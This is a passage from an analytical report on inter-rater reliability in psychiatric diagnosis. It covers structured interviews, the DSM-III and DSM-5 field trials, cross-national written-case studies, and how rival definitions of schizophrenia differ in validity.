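| Panic disorder | 0.88 | 0.58 |
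| Bipolar disorder | 0.79 | 0.84 |

Bipolar disorder is the exception, but only two people in the Norwegian sample had it. The other differences look like an effect of the method. However, the studies also used different patients and interviewers, so the table can't show that the method caused them.

Michael Chmielewski and colleagues dealt with this problem in *Method Matters* (2015) by using both methods in one study. They diagnosed 339 psychiatric patients with the SCID for DSM-IV. For 49 patients, a second judge scored an audio recording of the interview. For 218, an independent interviewer interviewed them again. The average kappa was 0.80 with recordings and 0.47 with separate interviews. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* also used separate interviews, but its clinicians used their usual interviewing methods.

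To see how large this gap is, take a disorder that each judge diagnoses in 30 of every 100 patients. With a kappa of 0.80, the two judges disagree about roughly 8 of the 100. With a kappa of 0.47, they disagree about 22. So about 14 of the 22 disagreements, or a little over 60%, would not appear if the second judge listened to a recording. (The percentage is the same for a rarer disorder, provided that its rate is the same under both methods.)

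When raters score the same recording, their disagreements can come only from observation and criterion variance. A second interview adds other sources of disagreement, because the interviewer may ask different follow-up questions and the patient may have changed or may answer differently. The gap between the two kappas is a rough measure of how much disagreement these sources add.

Real change in the patients doesn't seem to explain much of the disagreement. They also filled in questionnaires about their symptoms, and their answers were highly stable. Patients whose diagnosis changed were no more likely than others to report a change in symptoms. This isn't conclusive, because a difference between two questionnaire scores contains the errors of both, and a small real change can move someone across a diagnostic threshold. But if real change had caused most of the 14 disagreements, it should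 have shown up to some extent in the questionnaires.

That leaves information variance as the most likely main cause, even though every interviewer had the same booklet. Suppose the woman's first interviewer hears "there was a good patch once" and asks three more questions, while the second records a 1 and moves on. The SCID's rules allow both. Patients also contribute, since someone who has already spent two hours describing her symptoms may have learned that each "yes" brings another page of questions.

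Recordings also inflate reliability by revealing the first interviewer's opinion. If the interviewer skips the rest of the questions about mania, the listener knows that the interviewer scored the first one as absent, and hears no further answers that might suggest otherwise. The two can then agree perfectly because the interviewer didn't press further. Segal and colleagues praise a 1987 study by Riskind and colleagues for avoiding this problem. Its interviewers had to ask every question in the sections on major depression and generalised anxiety, whatever the first answers were. Judges who then watched the videotapes reached kappas of 0.72 and 0.79, well below the Norwegian figures for the same disorders. The patients differed, but lower agreement is what one would expect if skipped questions reveal the interviewer's opinion.

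So some of the 14 disagreements that don't show up with recordings may be differences of judgment that the listener had no chance to express. Even so, the result differs sharply from that of 1962, when Ward's pairs attributed 62.5% of their disagreements to the nomenclature. Chmielewski's interviewers used detailed criteria, and most of their disagreements seem to have come from differences between one interview and the next.

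The exact share is uncertain because a second judge rated recordings of only 49 patients, and other researchers have found better agreement between separate interviews. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews for Common Adult Psychiatric Disorders*, Xie, Nordgaard and colleagues (2026) pooled 46 studies with 8,146 participants and found a kappa of 0.65 for mental disorders. If kappa were typically 0.65 for separate interviews and 0.80 for recordings, using recordings would miss about 43% of disagreements instead of 60%.

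The pooled kappas ranged from 0.55 for schizophrenia and related psychoses to 0.81 for opioid use disorders. In a statement that HealthDay quoted, Laura Duncan, the senior author, said that structured interviews work better for conditions with clear behaviours or timelines than for those that depend on personal experience and interpretation. First objected that the analysis mixed fully scripted interviews, which should give more repeatable answers, with semi-structured ones. Duncan replied that her team had tried to separate the two, but it was often unclear from the original papers which kind had been used.

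### Training the interviewers

Research teams train interviewers partly so that they probe to the same extent and score borderline answers alike. Three of Zimmerman and Mattia's raters were research assistants with college degrees and no earlier experience with the interview. Over three months, each watched at least 20 interviews and conducted more than 20 under supervision. They then had to match a senior diagnostician exactly, or almost exactly, on five patients in a row. The whole team continued to discuss cases every week.

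The raters later reached a kappa of 1.0 for borderline personality disorder, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because it came from joint interviews with 17 patients, of whom perhaps two or three had the disorder. Such training also teaches raters to agree with their own seniors, so a team trained in another city might have learned to score the same answers differently.

Segal and colleagues complain that most SCID studies used experienced researchers who were committed to the interview's success. Their own interviewers were graduate students in clinical psychology who had practised mainly on role-played patients. An independent rater scored recordings of their interviews with 33 older adults, and kappa was 0.70 for major depression and 0.77 for anxiety disorders. Those figures are respectable for beginners, but because the rater worked from recordings, they don't measure how often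 another student interviewing the same patients would have obtained the same answers.

Training may need less time when the diagnostic question is narrow. In an international study of panic disorder at 13 sites, interviewers attended a two-day workshop and then reached a kappa of 0.87 on whether patients had the disorder. They agreed less on its subtypes, with kappas from 0.61 to 0.73. The researchers had already screened patients by telephone for panic symptoms, so interviewers didn't have to recognise panic disorder among patients with a wide range of other complaints.

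### Whether set questions miss what patients mean

The psychologist Drew Westen objected in 1997 to diagnosing personality disorders by asking patients direct questions. He argued that clinicians rely on the stories patients tell about their lives and on how they behave over many sessions. A man may honestly deny that his relationships are unstable and then, over three months, describe five friendships that each ended in a furious quarrel. An interviewer who asks him once and writes down "no" has missed the pattern, and a second interviewer who does the same will agree with the first.

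Zimmerman and Mattia replied with another result from their clinic. When psychiatrists saw the structured interview's findings before finishing their own evaluation, 9.2% of their patients' records mentioned borderline personality disorder, compared with 0.4% when they had not seen them. If clinicians thought direct questions were worthless, the findings should not have influenced them.

The reply is only partly convincing. The 9.2% represents 36 of 392 patients, and for 9 of these the record mentioned the disorder only as something to rule out. The psychiatrists diagnosed it in the other 27, or about 7%, roughly half the interview's rate. They evidently took the answers seriously but did not accept all of them as sufficient. Some may also have deferred to a colleague's conclusion, as Temerlin's psychiatrists did when they heard that a healthy man was psychotic.

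In *Does method matter?*, Kvig and Nilssen compared SCID diagnoses of 55 patients newly admitted to a hospital unit for psychotic disorders with "best-estimate" diagnoses, which clinicians reach together from all the available information. Agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.21. Kvig and Nilssen suggest that the SCID interviewers relied too much on what patients said about themselves, including patients who were concealing symptoms. They recommend that staff without a solid knowledge of psychopathology not use structured interviews in clinical practice.

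That is a good argument against treating the SCID as a questionnaire read aloud, but the SCID also lets an interviewer challenge an answer and ask for clarification. An interviewer who knows the disorders well can ask the man who reports no unstable relationships what became of his last few friends. Set questions can also be combined with free conversation. Aboraya designed an interview in which the patient first talks freely about why he or she has come, while the psychiatrist works in screening questions, and the closed questions come afterwards.

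First thinks the freedom to follow up makes diagnoses more accurate, but he acknowledges that it may also make patients' answers vary more from one session to the next. An interviewer who asks the depressed woman whether she has ever spent money she didn't have may learn about the two cars. An equally competent interviewer may ask about her sleep instead, and after eight years she may not remember how little she slept.

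## Whether agreement rose after DSM-III

Clinicians rarely use structured interviews outside research. For most American psychiatrists, the only change DSM-III made in 1980 was to add criteria to the manual, and they went on interviewing patients as before. How much this raised their agreement is a separate question from how closely trained interviewers can agree when they use a structured interview. Writers' answers range from a great deal to hardly at all.

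### The DSM-III field trials

Before DSM-III came out, its developers asked researchers and clinicians around the United States to pair up with a colleague, diagnose several patients independently and send in the results. Participants chose the patients themselves and interviewed them in their usual way. About a third of the patients had a joint interview, and the others had two separate ones.

In *DSM-III field trials*, Spitzer, Forman and Nee (1979) reported on the trials' first phase, which covered 281 adults. For the main clinical disorders, kappa was 0.78 in joint interviews and 0.66 in separate ones. For personality disorders and specific developmental disorders, which DSM-III places on a second list, kappa was 0.61 in joint interviews and 0.54 in separate ones. The manual's overall figure for the main clinical disorders is 0.72.

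Boberg and colleagues set the trials beside two earlier sources and one later one.

| Diagnosis | Six older studies | Helzer, 1977 | DSM-III trials | DSM-5 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Mania or bipolar I | 0.41 (all affective disorders) | 0.82 | 0.83 (all affective disorders) | 0.56 |
| Depression | Included above | 0.55 | Included above | 0.28 |
| Anxiety | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.20 (generalised anxiety) |

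In these numbers, agreement rose sharply in 1980 and had fallen sharply by 2013. Helzer's column casts doubt on the rise, because his psychiatrists had criteria and a structured interview but agreed on schizophrenia no better than psychiatrists had in the older studies.

### Kirk and Kutchins's critique

Almost everyone found the DSM-III reliability figures convincing. In 1984 the prominent psychiatrist Gerald Klerman wrote that "in principle, the reliability problem has been solved", and even critics of the manual agreed. In *The Myth of the Reliability of DSM*, Kirk and Kutchins (1994) re-examined the tables in the manual's appendix and were not convinced.

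Some of the kappas were based on very few patients. In the first phase, six of the 13 values for children were a perfect 1.0. Three of those six came from one patient each, one from two patients and two from four. When both clinicians give a diagnosis to the same single child and to nobody else, kappa is 1. If one of them had not given that child the diagnosis, kappa would have been 0.

The trials also measured agreement on broad classes of disorder. If one clinician diagnosed paranoid personality disorder and the other diagnosed narcissistic personality disorder, they counted as agreeing perfectly that the patient had a personality disorder. To see how much this can matter, suppose two psychiatrists assess 100 patients with the following results.

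| Diagnoses | Patients |
|---|---|
| Both say depression | 20 |
| Both say bipolar disorder | 5 |
| One says depression, the other bipolar disorder | 10 |
| One says depression, the other no affective disorder | 6 |
| Neither diagnoses an affective disorder | 59 |

If the disagreements fall evenly in both directions, kappa for "affective disorder" is 0.87. For depression it is 0.60 and for bipolar disorder 0.44. A psychiatrist deciding whether to prescribe lithium, the classic treatment for bipolar disorder, needs the narrower diagnosis.

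Kirk and Kutchins also objected to how the reliability figures were described. In 1974, when Spitzer was arguing that psychiatry needed a new manual, he and Fleiss had called diagnoses with kappas of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 "only satisfactory" and those between about 0.3 and 0.7 "no better than fair". The 0.66 from separate interviews falls in both ranges. In 1980 DSM-III's appendix called reliability for most classes "quite good", and an article two years later called it "extremely good". The developers also claimed far greater reliability than under DSM-II, although no study had compared clinicians' use of the two manuals on comparable patients.

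The trials can reasonably be defended. They used ordinary clinicians, ordinary interviewing and, for most patients, separate interviews, which make agreement harder to reach. Even so, the kappa of 0.66 is above the average of 0.52 across the categories in Spitzer and Fleiss's six older studies. The tiny samples weaken the evidence against DSM-III as well as the evidence for it, since a kappa from one patient shows very little whether it is 0 or 1.

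Spitzer, Forman and Nee suggested that the improvement might have come from changes in the classification, the separate listing of personality disorders, fuller descriptions or the criteria, but the trials could not separate these causes. The results are compatible with a moderate rise in agreement, and Kirk and Kutchins allowed that "possibly somewhat better" would have been a fair description. Their stronger conclusion, that reliability was much the same as 30 years before, depends heavily on the 1992 SCID study, which found a kappa of 0.61 among patients. Comparing that study with earlier ones also means comparing different patients, disorders and ways of interviewing.

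### The DSM-5 field trials

The trials for the fourth edition did little to settle whether agreement had risen. They mostly used selected patients and structured interviews, often had clinicians rate the same videotape, and aimed mainly to measure how new criteria would change the number of people diagnosed. For the fifth edition, the American Psychiatric Association returned to ordinary clinical interviews and tightened nearly every other part of the trial design.

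It chose eleven academic centres, seven for adults and four for children, from 49 applicants. Staff screened patients as they came to the clinic and sorted them by their existing diagnosis or symptoms, so that rarer disorders would be well represented. Two randomly assigned clinicians, neither of whom knew any earlier diagnosis, then saw each patient on separate occasions. The clinicians interviewed as they normally would and afterwards filled in a computerised checklist of the criteria that supported their diagnosis. Patients with several disorders or an unclear clinical picture remained in the study.

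*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* reports usable kappas for 23 diagnoses. Among adults, agreement was highest for major neurocognitive disorder, the new name for dementia (0.78), and post-traumatic stress disorder (0.67). Kappa was 0.56 for bipolar I disorder, 0.46 for schizophrenia, 0.40 for alcohol use disorder, 0.28 for major depression and 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder. For a proposed new diagnosis of mixed anxiety and depression, two clinicians agreed no more often than they would by chance.

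A patient will want to know how likely the next doctor is to make the same diagnosis, which a kappa of 0.28 does not show directly. If two clinicians each diagnose a disorder in a proportion *p* of patients, the chance that the second confirms a diagnosis made by the first is *p* + kappa × (1 − *p*). For some of the sites, this formula gives the following results.

| Diagnosis and site | Kappa | Patients diagnosed | Chance that the second clinician confirms |
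|---|---|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress disorder, Houston | 0.69 | 42% | 82% |
| Bipolar I disorder, Mayo Clinic | 0.73 | 25% | 80% |
| Bipolar I disorder, San Antonio | 0.27 | 28% | 47% |
| Schizophrenia, Toronto | 0.50 | 37% | 69% |
| Major depression, Houston | 0.25 | 36% | 52% |
| Major depression, San Antonio | 0.13 | 19% | 30% |
| Generalised anxiety disorder, Philadelphia | 0.20 | 20% | 36% |

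In Houston, then, at least one clinician diagnosed major depression in about 53 of every 100 patients, and both did so in about 19.

In the two rows for bipolar I disorder, kappa was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. Clinicians at both sites used the same criteria and the same checklist, and the disorder was about equally common at each, so neither the wording nor the base rate can explain the gap. Borderline personality disorder shows a similar gap between Toronto (0.75) and Houston (0.34). Either the patients in San Antonio and Houston were harder to diagnose, or the clinicians there differed more from one another.

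### Design, patients and criteria

Agreement on schizophrenia fell from 0.81 to 0.46 with DSM-5, but Kraemer, a measurement expert who served on the DSM-5 task force, argued that earlier methods had inflated the figures. Psychiatric News' *DSM Developers Employ Strategies to Strengthen Diagnostic Reliability* reports her reasons. Some earlier studies relied on shared interviews and recordings. Some also compared obviously ill people with obviously well ones, which leaves out the patients on whom errors are most common, and used expert raters, who agree with each other more than ordinary clinicians do.

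Only part of this applies to DSM-III. Joint interviews did raise its figures, by about 0.12 judging from the first phase, where kappa was 0.78 for joint interviews and 0.66 for separate ones. Since only a third of patients had joint interviews, dropping them would have lowered an overall kappa by much less than the 0.35 lost on schizophrenia. The DSM-III trials also didn't rely on structured interviews. The more important change is probably that clinicians no longer chose their patients and partners. A psychiatrist asked to contribute a few cases may well pick ones that make good examples, and a colleague from the same workplace is likely to share some of that psychiatrist's habits, but nobody measured either effect.

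Patients' other disorders also affect agreement. At the Houston site, only a minority of the patients with depression, post-traumatic stress, alcohol problems or generalised anxiety had just one of the four. Suppose a veteran has nightmares, drinks heavily, sleeps badly and has lost interest in everything. One clinician works through the criteria and records all four disorders, while another decides that post-traumatic stress explains all the symptoms. They agree on post-traumatic stress and disagree on the other three. Kappa at Houston was likewise higher for post-traumatic stress than for the others. DSM-III's hierarchy of exclusions would have prevented some of these disagreements, because major depression, for example, displaced generalised anxiety. Dropping many of those exclusions kept information about the lower-ranked disorders but may really have lowered agreement.

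The wording of the individual criteria can't explain much of the *change* in agreement. Major depression had the same criteria in the DSM-5 trials as in DSM-IV. For generalised anxiety disorder, the researchers calculated agreement under both the old and the proposed criteria and found no substantial difference. Kappa for major depression was 0.64 in the 1992 SCID study, which used separate interviewers and very similar criteria, but less than half that in the DSM-5 trials.

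The criteria may still partly explain why agreement on depression is low. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, points out that the criteria for major depression cover everyone from gravely disabled patients to many people who never seek treatment. A category that wide will include many people near its edge, where one doubtful answer changes the diagnosis. The editorial also notes that the clinicians had to decide after a single interview, with hardly any information from relatives or records. A doctor who could see the patient again in two weeks might do better.

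All this casts as much doubt on the rise in the table as on the fall. If differences in patients and procedure can lower agreement on schizophrenia from 0.81 to 0.46 under criteria that changed only modestly, they could also have raised it from 0.57 to 0.81 even if the new criteria had no effect. (The DSM-5 figure of 0.46 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.59, so it isn't clearly lower than the 0.57 from before DSM-III.) Nobody has run the experiment that would settle whether the criteria raised agreement, in which clinicians are randomly assigned to the old manual or the new one and diagnose the same patients.

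### How much agreement is enough

In January 2012, before the DSM-5 results came out, Kraemer and four colleagues on the project published an article on what to expect. Mad in America's *How Reliable is the DSM-5?* quotes their standards. A kappa above 0.8 would "be almost miraculous", 0.6 to 0.8 would be "cause for celebration", 0.4 to 0.6 was a "realistic goal", and 0.2 to 0.4 would be acceptable. Spitzer and Fleiss had considered only values above 0.7 satisfactory, so a result that would have been unsatisfactory for DSM-II could now count as a success for DSM-5. The official report of the results, published a year later, was a little stricter than the article, calling 0.40 to 0.59 "good" but 0.20 to 0.39 "questionable".

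Kraemer based her case on comparisons with the rest of medicine. According to Psychiatric News' *DSM-5 Emphasizes Diagnostic Reliability* (2012), she and her colleagues wrote that kappas for other medical diagnoses sometimes reach 0.6 to 0.8 but more often fall between 0.4 and 0.6. Repeated examinations of the eyelid lining for anaemia give kappas of 0.36 and 0.60, and findings from pelvic examinations range from 0.07 to 0.26. She also argued that a moderate amount of error can obscure the weak signal from a rare disorder, as in the clinic with a 5% base rate earlier in this report.

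The comparison with medicine is less reassuring than it sounds. A doctor who suspects anaemia from a pale eyelid orders a blood count to check, but a psychiatrist has no equivalent test. The medical examples were also few, and in another of them, a study of children's skin infections, the researchers had described their own kappas of about 0.4 as poor agreement. Ordinary clinicians in the DSM-III trials had reached 0.66 in separate interviews. Even allowing for their choice of patients, this suggests that 0.4 is not the upper limit.

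*A Response to "How Reliable Is Reliable Enough?"* (Psychiatric Times, 2012) objected that low agreement in a trial should count against the proposal being tested, because the idea may be bad or the wording too ambiguous for clinicians to use. The objection is fair for the new diagnosis of mixed anxiety and depression, where agreement was no better than chance. It is less clearly fair for major depression, because the criteria had not changed and had produced much better agreement elsewhere.

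I doubt that any single threshold makes sense, because the cost of disagreement depends on the choice that follows from it.

Mistaking bipolar disorder for depression can lead to years of the wrong treatment, but mistaking generalised anxiety for depression may do little harm if the same drug treats both.

### Nine written cases in 19 countries

The kappas from the field trials are all hard to interpret because the two clinicians had usually heard different things from the patient. In 2025, Boberg and colleagues removed that source of disagreement by giving 1,038 doctors written cases. Of these doctors, 639 were psychiatrists, 282 were psychiatrists in training and 117 were other doctors working in adult psychiatry. Local collaborators recruited them through professional networks and translated the cases. Most doctors diagnosed two cases and some only one, which made 1,902 diagnoses in all.

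The researchers wrote seven of the cases to resemble everyday patients while meeting the ICD-10 criteria for a particular disorder. Senior psychiatrists independently reviewed the intended diagnoses. The other two cases, 3 and 6, came from the official ICD-10 casebook and were included to check that the new cases weren't unusual. The last column below is calculated from the distribution of answers.

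| Case | Intended diagnosis | Most common answers | Chance that two doctors agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Schizophrenia | Obsessive–compulsive disorder 41%, schizophrenia 37% | 31% |
| 2 | Schizophrenia | Personality disorder 45%, schizophrenia 43% | 39% |
| 3 | Schizophrenia | Schizophrenia 54%, bipolar disorder 25% | 35% |
| 4 | Schizotypal disorder | Schizotypal disorder 38%, autism 21%, schizophrenia 13% | 22% |
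| 5 | Bipolar disorder | Bipolar disorder 94% | 88% |
| 6 | Depression | Depression 88% | 77% |
| 7 | Generalised anxiety disorder | Anxiety disorder 73%, depression 17% | 56% |
| 8 | Obsessive–compulsive disorder | Obsessive–compulsive disorder 92% | 85% |
| 9 | Emotionally unstable personality disorder | Personality disorder 72%, bipolar disorder 13% | 54% |

Case 4 describes schizotypal disorder, a lasting pattern of odd thinking and behaviour that ICD-10 groups with schizophrenia. Two doctors would agree about 32% of the time on average on the four cases from that group, and about 72% of the time on the other five. The overall alpha of 0.48 and raw agreement of about 55% therefore depend a good deal on the choice of cases. Boberg and colleagues included three cases of schizophrenia partly because earlier research had found it difficult to diagnose. Agreement should be higher than 55%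 in a clinic that mainly treats anxiety and depression, and lower on a ward for psychotic patients.

Some features of the study made agreement easier. The doctors chose from 30 diagnoses instead of more than 200, and the analysis counted any two personality disorders, or any two anxiety disorders, as a match. The doctors who volunteered may also care more about diagnosis than their colleagues do. For these reasons, and because everyone had identical information, Boberg and colleagues suggest that 0.48 may be an upper bound on agreement in ordinary practice. That goes too far, because doctors reading a written case can't ask the patient what he meant, as they could in an interview. Kirk and Kutchins report that when the DSM-III developers tried written case summaries, kappas were lower than for live interviews.

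Surprisingly, experience made no clear difference to agreement. Psychiatrists had an alpha of 0.50 and the other two groups had 0.45 each, a gap that could be due to chance. If clinicians disagreed mainly because they didn't know the manual, we would expect those with more practice to agree more. But experience can also strengthen a clinician's own habits, as it seems to have done among the uncalibrated raters in the 2009 study of depression ratings.

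### Unclear criteria or unused ones

ICD-10 ranks schizophrenia above obsessive–compulsive disorder and personality disorder, so a patient who meets the criteria for schizophrenia should get that as the main diagnosis even if compulsions are more conspicuous. Boberg and colleagues found that the doctors did not apply this order consistently. They think many doctors focused on a salient feature, such as obsessions, and gave too little weight to psychotic symptoms that should have determined the diagnosis.

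Nobody had told the doctors to work through the criteria, and the researchers acknowledge that their results may describe everyday judgement rather than what happens when people follow the rules. The results therefore don't establish that the criteria were clear and the doctors ignored them. The doctors were evidently not guessing either, since they recognised obsessive–compulsive disorder almost unanimously in Case 8, where it was the intended diagnosis.

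But doctors could have answered Case 1 wrongly for several reasons, only one of which is that they didn't use the criteria. A student might wash his hands for hours because he is certain that strangers have put poison on every door handle. One doctor recognises a familiar picture and chooses obsessive–compulsive disorder without thinking about the manual. Another uses the criteria but takes the student's certainty for an obsession rather than a delusion, a distinction the criteria may not draw clearly enough. This doctor sees no psychotic symptom and so has no reason to apply the order of precedence. A third accepts that the belief is a delusion and knows the order, but rejects the criteria because he disagrees with it.

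Boberg and colleagues collected diagnoses but no ratings of individual symptoms, so they can't say how many doctors were of each kind. Case 3, an official teaching example of schizophrenia from the casebook, gives a small clue. Only 54% of doctors diagnosed schizophrenia, and it is hard to believe that nearly half would have missed it with the criteria open in front of them, since the case was meant to illustrate those criteria. Case 4 is weak evidence the other way. The answers were spread over at least five diagnoses, and neglecting a single rule about precedence would be unlikely to scatter them so widely.

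A follow-up could give half the doctors the ICD-10 criteria and require them to mark each one as met or not before choosing a diagnosis. A large rise in agreement on Case 1 would mean the doctors had not been using the criteria. If agreement barely changed, researchers could see from the marks which criterion the doctors read differently. The DSM-5 trials used a similar checklist, but clinicians filled it in after the interview to support a diagnosis they had already made. A clinician who had settled on post-traumatic stress disorder might never have considered the criteria for depression.

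### Routine diagnoses in Copenhagen

Danish psychiatrists used ICD-8, which describes typical patients much as DSM-II does, until 1994, when Denmark made the detailed research version of the ICD-10 criteria its standard for everyday clinical work. In *Variability in clinical diagnoses during the ICD-8 and ICD-10 era*, Nordgaard, Jessen and colleagues (2016) expected the change to make hospitals' diagnoses more alike. They compared discharge diagnoses from five psychiatric departments in greater Copenhagen in 1980–1985 and 2001–2010, with about 50,000 patients in each period. Each department served its own district and admitted patients whatever their diagnosis, and the districts were socially similar.

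Under ICD-8, the share of patients with schizophrenia ranged from 10.2% to 18.5% across departments. Under ICD-10, it ranged from 18.8% to 28.2%. The gap grew slightly in percentage points but shrank somewhat as a ratio. For affective disorders, the range was 12.2% to 19.9% under ICD-8 and 19.5% to 35.0% under ICD-10, so the gap grew on both measures. The mix of diagnoses within each department also did not generally become steadier from year to year.

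Like the earlier comparisons of wards and cities, this is indirect evidence. The number of psychiatric beds more than halved between the two periods, and Nordgaard and colleagues list many other influences that they could not control. Still, if the criteria had greatly reduced disagreement, one would expect the differences among five similar departments to have narrowed at least somewhat overall.

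Schizotypal disorder suggests why the departments continued to differ. A psychiatrist trained in the United States introduced the concept to Danish clinical practice in the 1970s, while he was a leading physician at one department. He also trained the psychiatrists who later ran a second department and built a research programme around schizophrenia and related conditions. Under ICD-10, that second department gave the diagnosis to 7.6% of its patients, and the other four gave it to between 1.4% and 2.6%. The second department's psychiatrists may have been finding real cases that the others missed, as the interviewers in Rhode Island probably did with borderline personality disorder. In the first department, researchers had meanwhile turned to other subjects, and the rate had fallen from 2.8% to 1.4%, although both departments were now using the same written criteria.

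## Why agreement on a diagnosis does not show that it is correct

If every psychiatrist in Copenhagen had applied the ICD-10 criteria identically, the departments' figures would probably have been much closer, but that agreement would not have shown whether ICD-10 contains the right criteria. Endicott and colleagues encountered this problem in *Diagnostic Criteria for Schizophrenia* (1982), when they applied several rival sets of written criteria to the same patients. The sets were about equally reliable, but the broadest gave seven times as many diagnoses of schizophrenia as the narrowest. At least six of every seven patients diagnosed with schizophrenia under the broadest set therefore did not receive that diagnosis under the narrowest.

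Writing a rule removes disagreement among the people who use it, but it doesn't determine which rule they should use. Two airlines can each use a metal frame to check the size of hand luggage and never make a mistake, yet accept different bags because their frames are different sizes.

Researchers later used newer definitions to rediagnose the 250 consecutive admissions in the English half of the US–UK project's first comparison. *Schizophrenia: yesterday's concept* (Brockington, 1992) lists the results.

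| Method of diagnosis | Patients with schizophrenia, out of 250 |
|---|---|
| Hospital staff | 85 |
| Project psychiatrists, using the international classification | 65 |
| Catego, a computer program | 55 |
| Research Diagnostic Criteria (RDC) | 28 |
| DSM-III | 19 |

Catego relies largely on the "first-rank symptoms" of the German psychiatrist Kurt Schneider, such as voices that comment on the patient and thoughts that seem to come from someone else. The RDC require similar symptoms but exclude patients with mood disorders, which roughly halves the number who qualify. DSM-III also requires evidence of a long illness and social decline. Even if one psychiatrist applied Catego's rules perfectly and another applied DSM-III's perfectly, they would disagree about 36 patients, assuming all 19 of the DSM-III patients were among Catego's 55. Their kappa would be 0.45.

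Brockington calls the rival definitions a "tower of Babel of precise but conflicting criteria". He thinks they conflict because "schizophrenia" combines three separate ideas: a decline into lasting disability, a division within the mind (as when a patient's own thoughts seem alien), and elaborate systems of delusion. Many patients show only one of these in a marked form. Committees can choose different criteria without misapplying anything. One that cares most about decline will require a long illness, and one that cares most about the divided mind will require certain kinds of voices.

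Even a single set of criteria can give different results if psychiatrists use different instruments to apply it. *Spurious precision* describes 50 patients at an Australian service for first episodes of psychosis. Independent raters diagnosed them under DSM-III-R in four ways, three with published instruments and one by the consensus of an expert team. Any two methods gave the same diagnosis for only 66% to 76% of patients. Two research teams can therefore follow the same manual, each reach a high kappa with its own instrument, and still disagree with each other on a quarter to a third of patients.

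### Judging criteria by what happens later

There is no blood test for schizophrenia, so researchers have to judge a definition by what else they can learn from it about patients. In 1970 Robins and Guze proposed five kinds of evidence that a diagnosis is valid: a clear clinical description, laboratory findings, separation from other disorders, follow-up and family studies. Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, recount how Robins and Guze used this evidence to argue that "good prognosis schizophrenia" was a different illness, not a mild form of schizophrenia. DSM-III accordingly separates schizophrenia from a shorter illness, schizophreniform disorder.

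Follow-up studies do show differences between definitions. *Definitions of schizophrenia* (Brockington, Kendell and Leff, 1978) compared ten. The Feighner criteria proved too strict, and Schneider's symptoms predicted patients' later condition poorly. Four definitions, including the RDC and Catego, did relatively well and also agreed with one another somewhat better than the rest did.

*A comparison of nine systems to diagnose schizophrenia* (1982) describes a similar test, in which researchers rediagnosed 283 patients from their hospital files without knowing what had later happened to them. Schneider's symptoms again did not predict outcome. Of the systems with explicit rules, DSM-III predicted it best. But the best predictor of all was the distinction between "process" schizophrenia and other kinds, even though it has no explicit rules and the researchers did not expect different psychiatrists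 to apply it consistently.

DSM-III's definition of schizophrenia predicts outcome well partly because it requires six months of illness. In *The predictive validity of a diagnosis of schizophrenia* (1997), researchers applied four definitions to 99 patients in their first episode of psychosis and compared the diagnoses with the patients' condition 13 years later. DSM-III-R and ICD-10 predicted outcome well, ICD-9 predicted disability but not symptoms, and Catego's main category for schizophrenia predicted neither. DSM-III-R's predictions got worse when the researchers removed the six-month requirement, and the other three definitions' predictions improved when they added it.

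So the six-month rule accounted for DSM-III-R's advantage. A cough that has lasted three months is more likely to be there next month than one that began yesterday, whatever its cause. The rule is useful because patients and doctors want such predictions, but its success is weak evidence that the symptoms on the list belong to one disorder. The rule also makes the diagnosis hard to use when a patient first falls ill, which is when a doctor has to choose a treatment.

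Family studies provide a different test. If schizophrenia runs in families, a good definition should pick out patients whose relatives have high rates of it. *Competing Definitions of Schizophrenia* (Jansson and Parnas, 2007) reviewed 92 studies that had applied rival definitions to the same patients. Schneider's symptoms did badly on this test too, since they were not associated with a family history of schizophrenia. Patients who met most of the definitions were more severely ill than the others, but they did not seem to form an especially valid group, so studying only those patients did not solve the problem.

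The two tests can favour different definitions. Kendell and Jablensky think that DSM-IV's narrow definition is particularly useful for predicting outcome, but that a much broader one, covering a "spectrum" of related conditions, is better for identifying a strongly inherited syndrome. A psychiatrist planning a patient's care and a geneticist could each have good reasons to reject the other's criteria.

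### The case for agreement first

The developers of DSM-III knew that they had not answered these questions. The manual's introduction warns that most of the criteria rest on clinical judgement and "have not yet been fully validated" against course, outcome, family history or response to treatment. According to *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* (Montero-Espinoza, 2025), the task force had too little evidence to validate the categories in 1980, so it regarded validation as a later step and hoped that better reliability would lead to it. Spitzer and Fleiss had argued in 1974 that a reliable system may be invalid, but "assuredly an unreliable system must be invalid".

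One practical reason for this order is that a written definition can fail a test. If a study finds that the relatives of patients who meet the definition are no more ill than other people, and a second team gets the same result, researchers can change the definition.

The rest of the case is statistical. Random errors of measurement weaken the correlation between any two things:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

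Kraemer (1979), in *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability*, showed that kappa can serve as the reliability in this formula when the measures are yes-or-no diagnoses. Suppose the true correlation between having schizophrenia and having a parent who had a serious mental illness is 0.30, and researchers assess the parents with a kappa of 0.80. If kappa for the patients' diagnoses is 0.57, as in the studies before DSM-III, they will observe, on average, a correlation of 0.30 × √(0.57 × 0.80), or about 0.20. If kappa for the patients' diagnoses is 0.81, as in the DSM-III field trials, they will observe about 0.24.

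That seemingly small gain has a larger effect on how many patients a study needs. Researchers need about 100 / (0.57 × 0.80) = 219 patients in the first case and 154 in the second to have the same chance of detecting the correlation as a study of 100 patients with perfect diagnoses. Imperfect diagnoses also shrink the differences between groups. In Kraemer's model, if people who clearly have the disorder differ from those who clearly don't by 10 points on a hormone test, researchers whose diagnoses have a kappa of 0.57 will find an average difference of 5.7 points.

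These calculations support a weaker conclusion than Spitzer and Fleiss drew. With a kappa of 0.57, a diagnosis can still correlate as highly as √0.57, or 0.75, with something measured perfectly. Researchers can test an unreliable category if they recruit enough patients, and the "process" distinction did predict outcome. Kraemer also suggests combining several independent judgements of each patient. If one rating has a reliability of 0.40, the average of three has 0.67 and the average of five has 0.77, without any change to the criteria.

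More seriously for this strategy, the formula treats as error only what varies from one judgement to the next. If a rule leads every psychiatrist to misdiagnose the same patients in the same way, their reliability is perfect and the formula makes no correction. The "true correlation" is then the correlation between parents' illness and whatever the rule picks out, which may not be schizophrenia.

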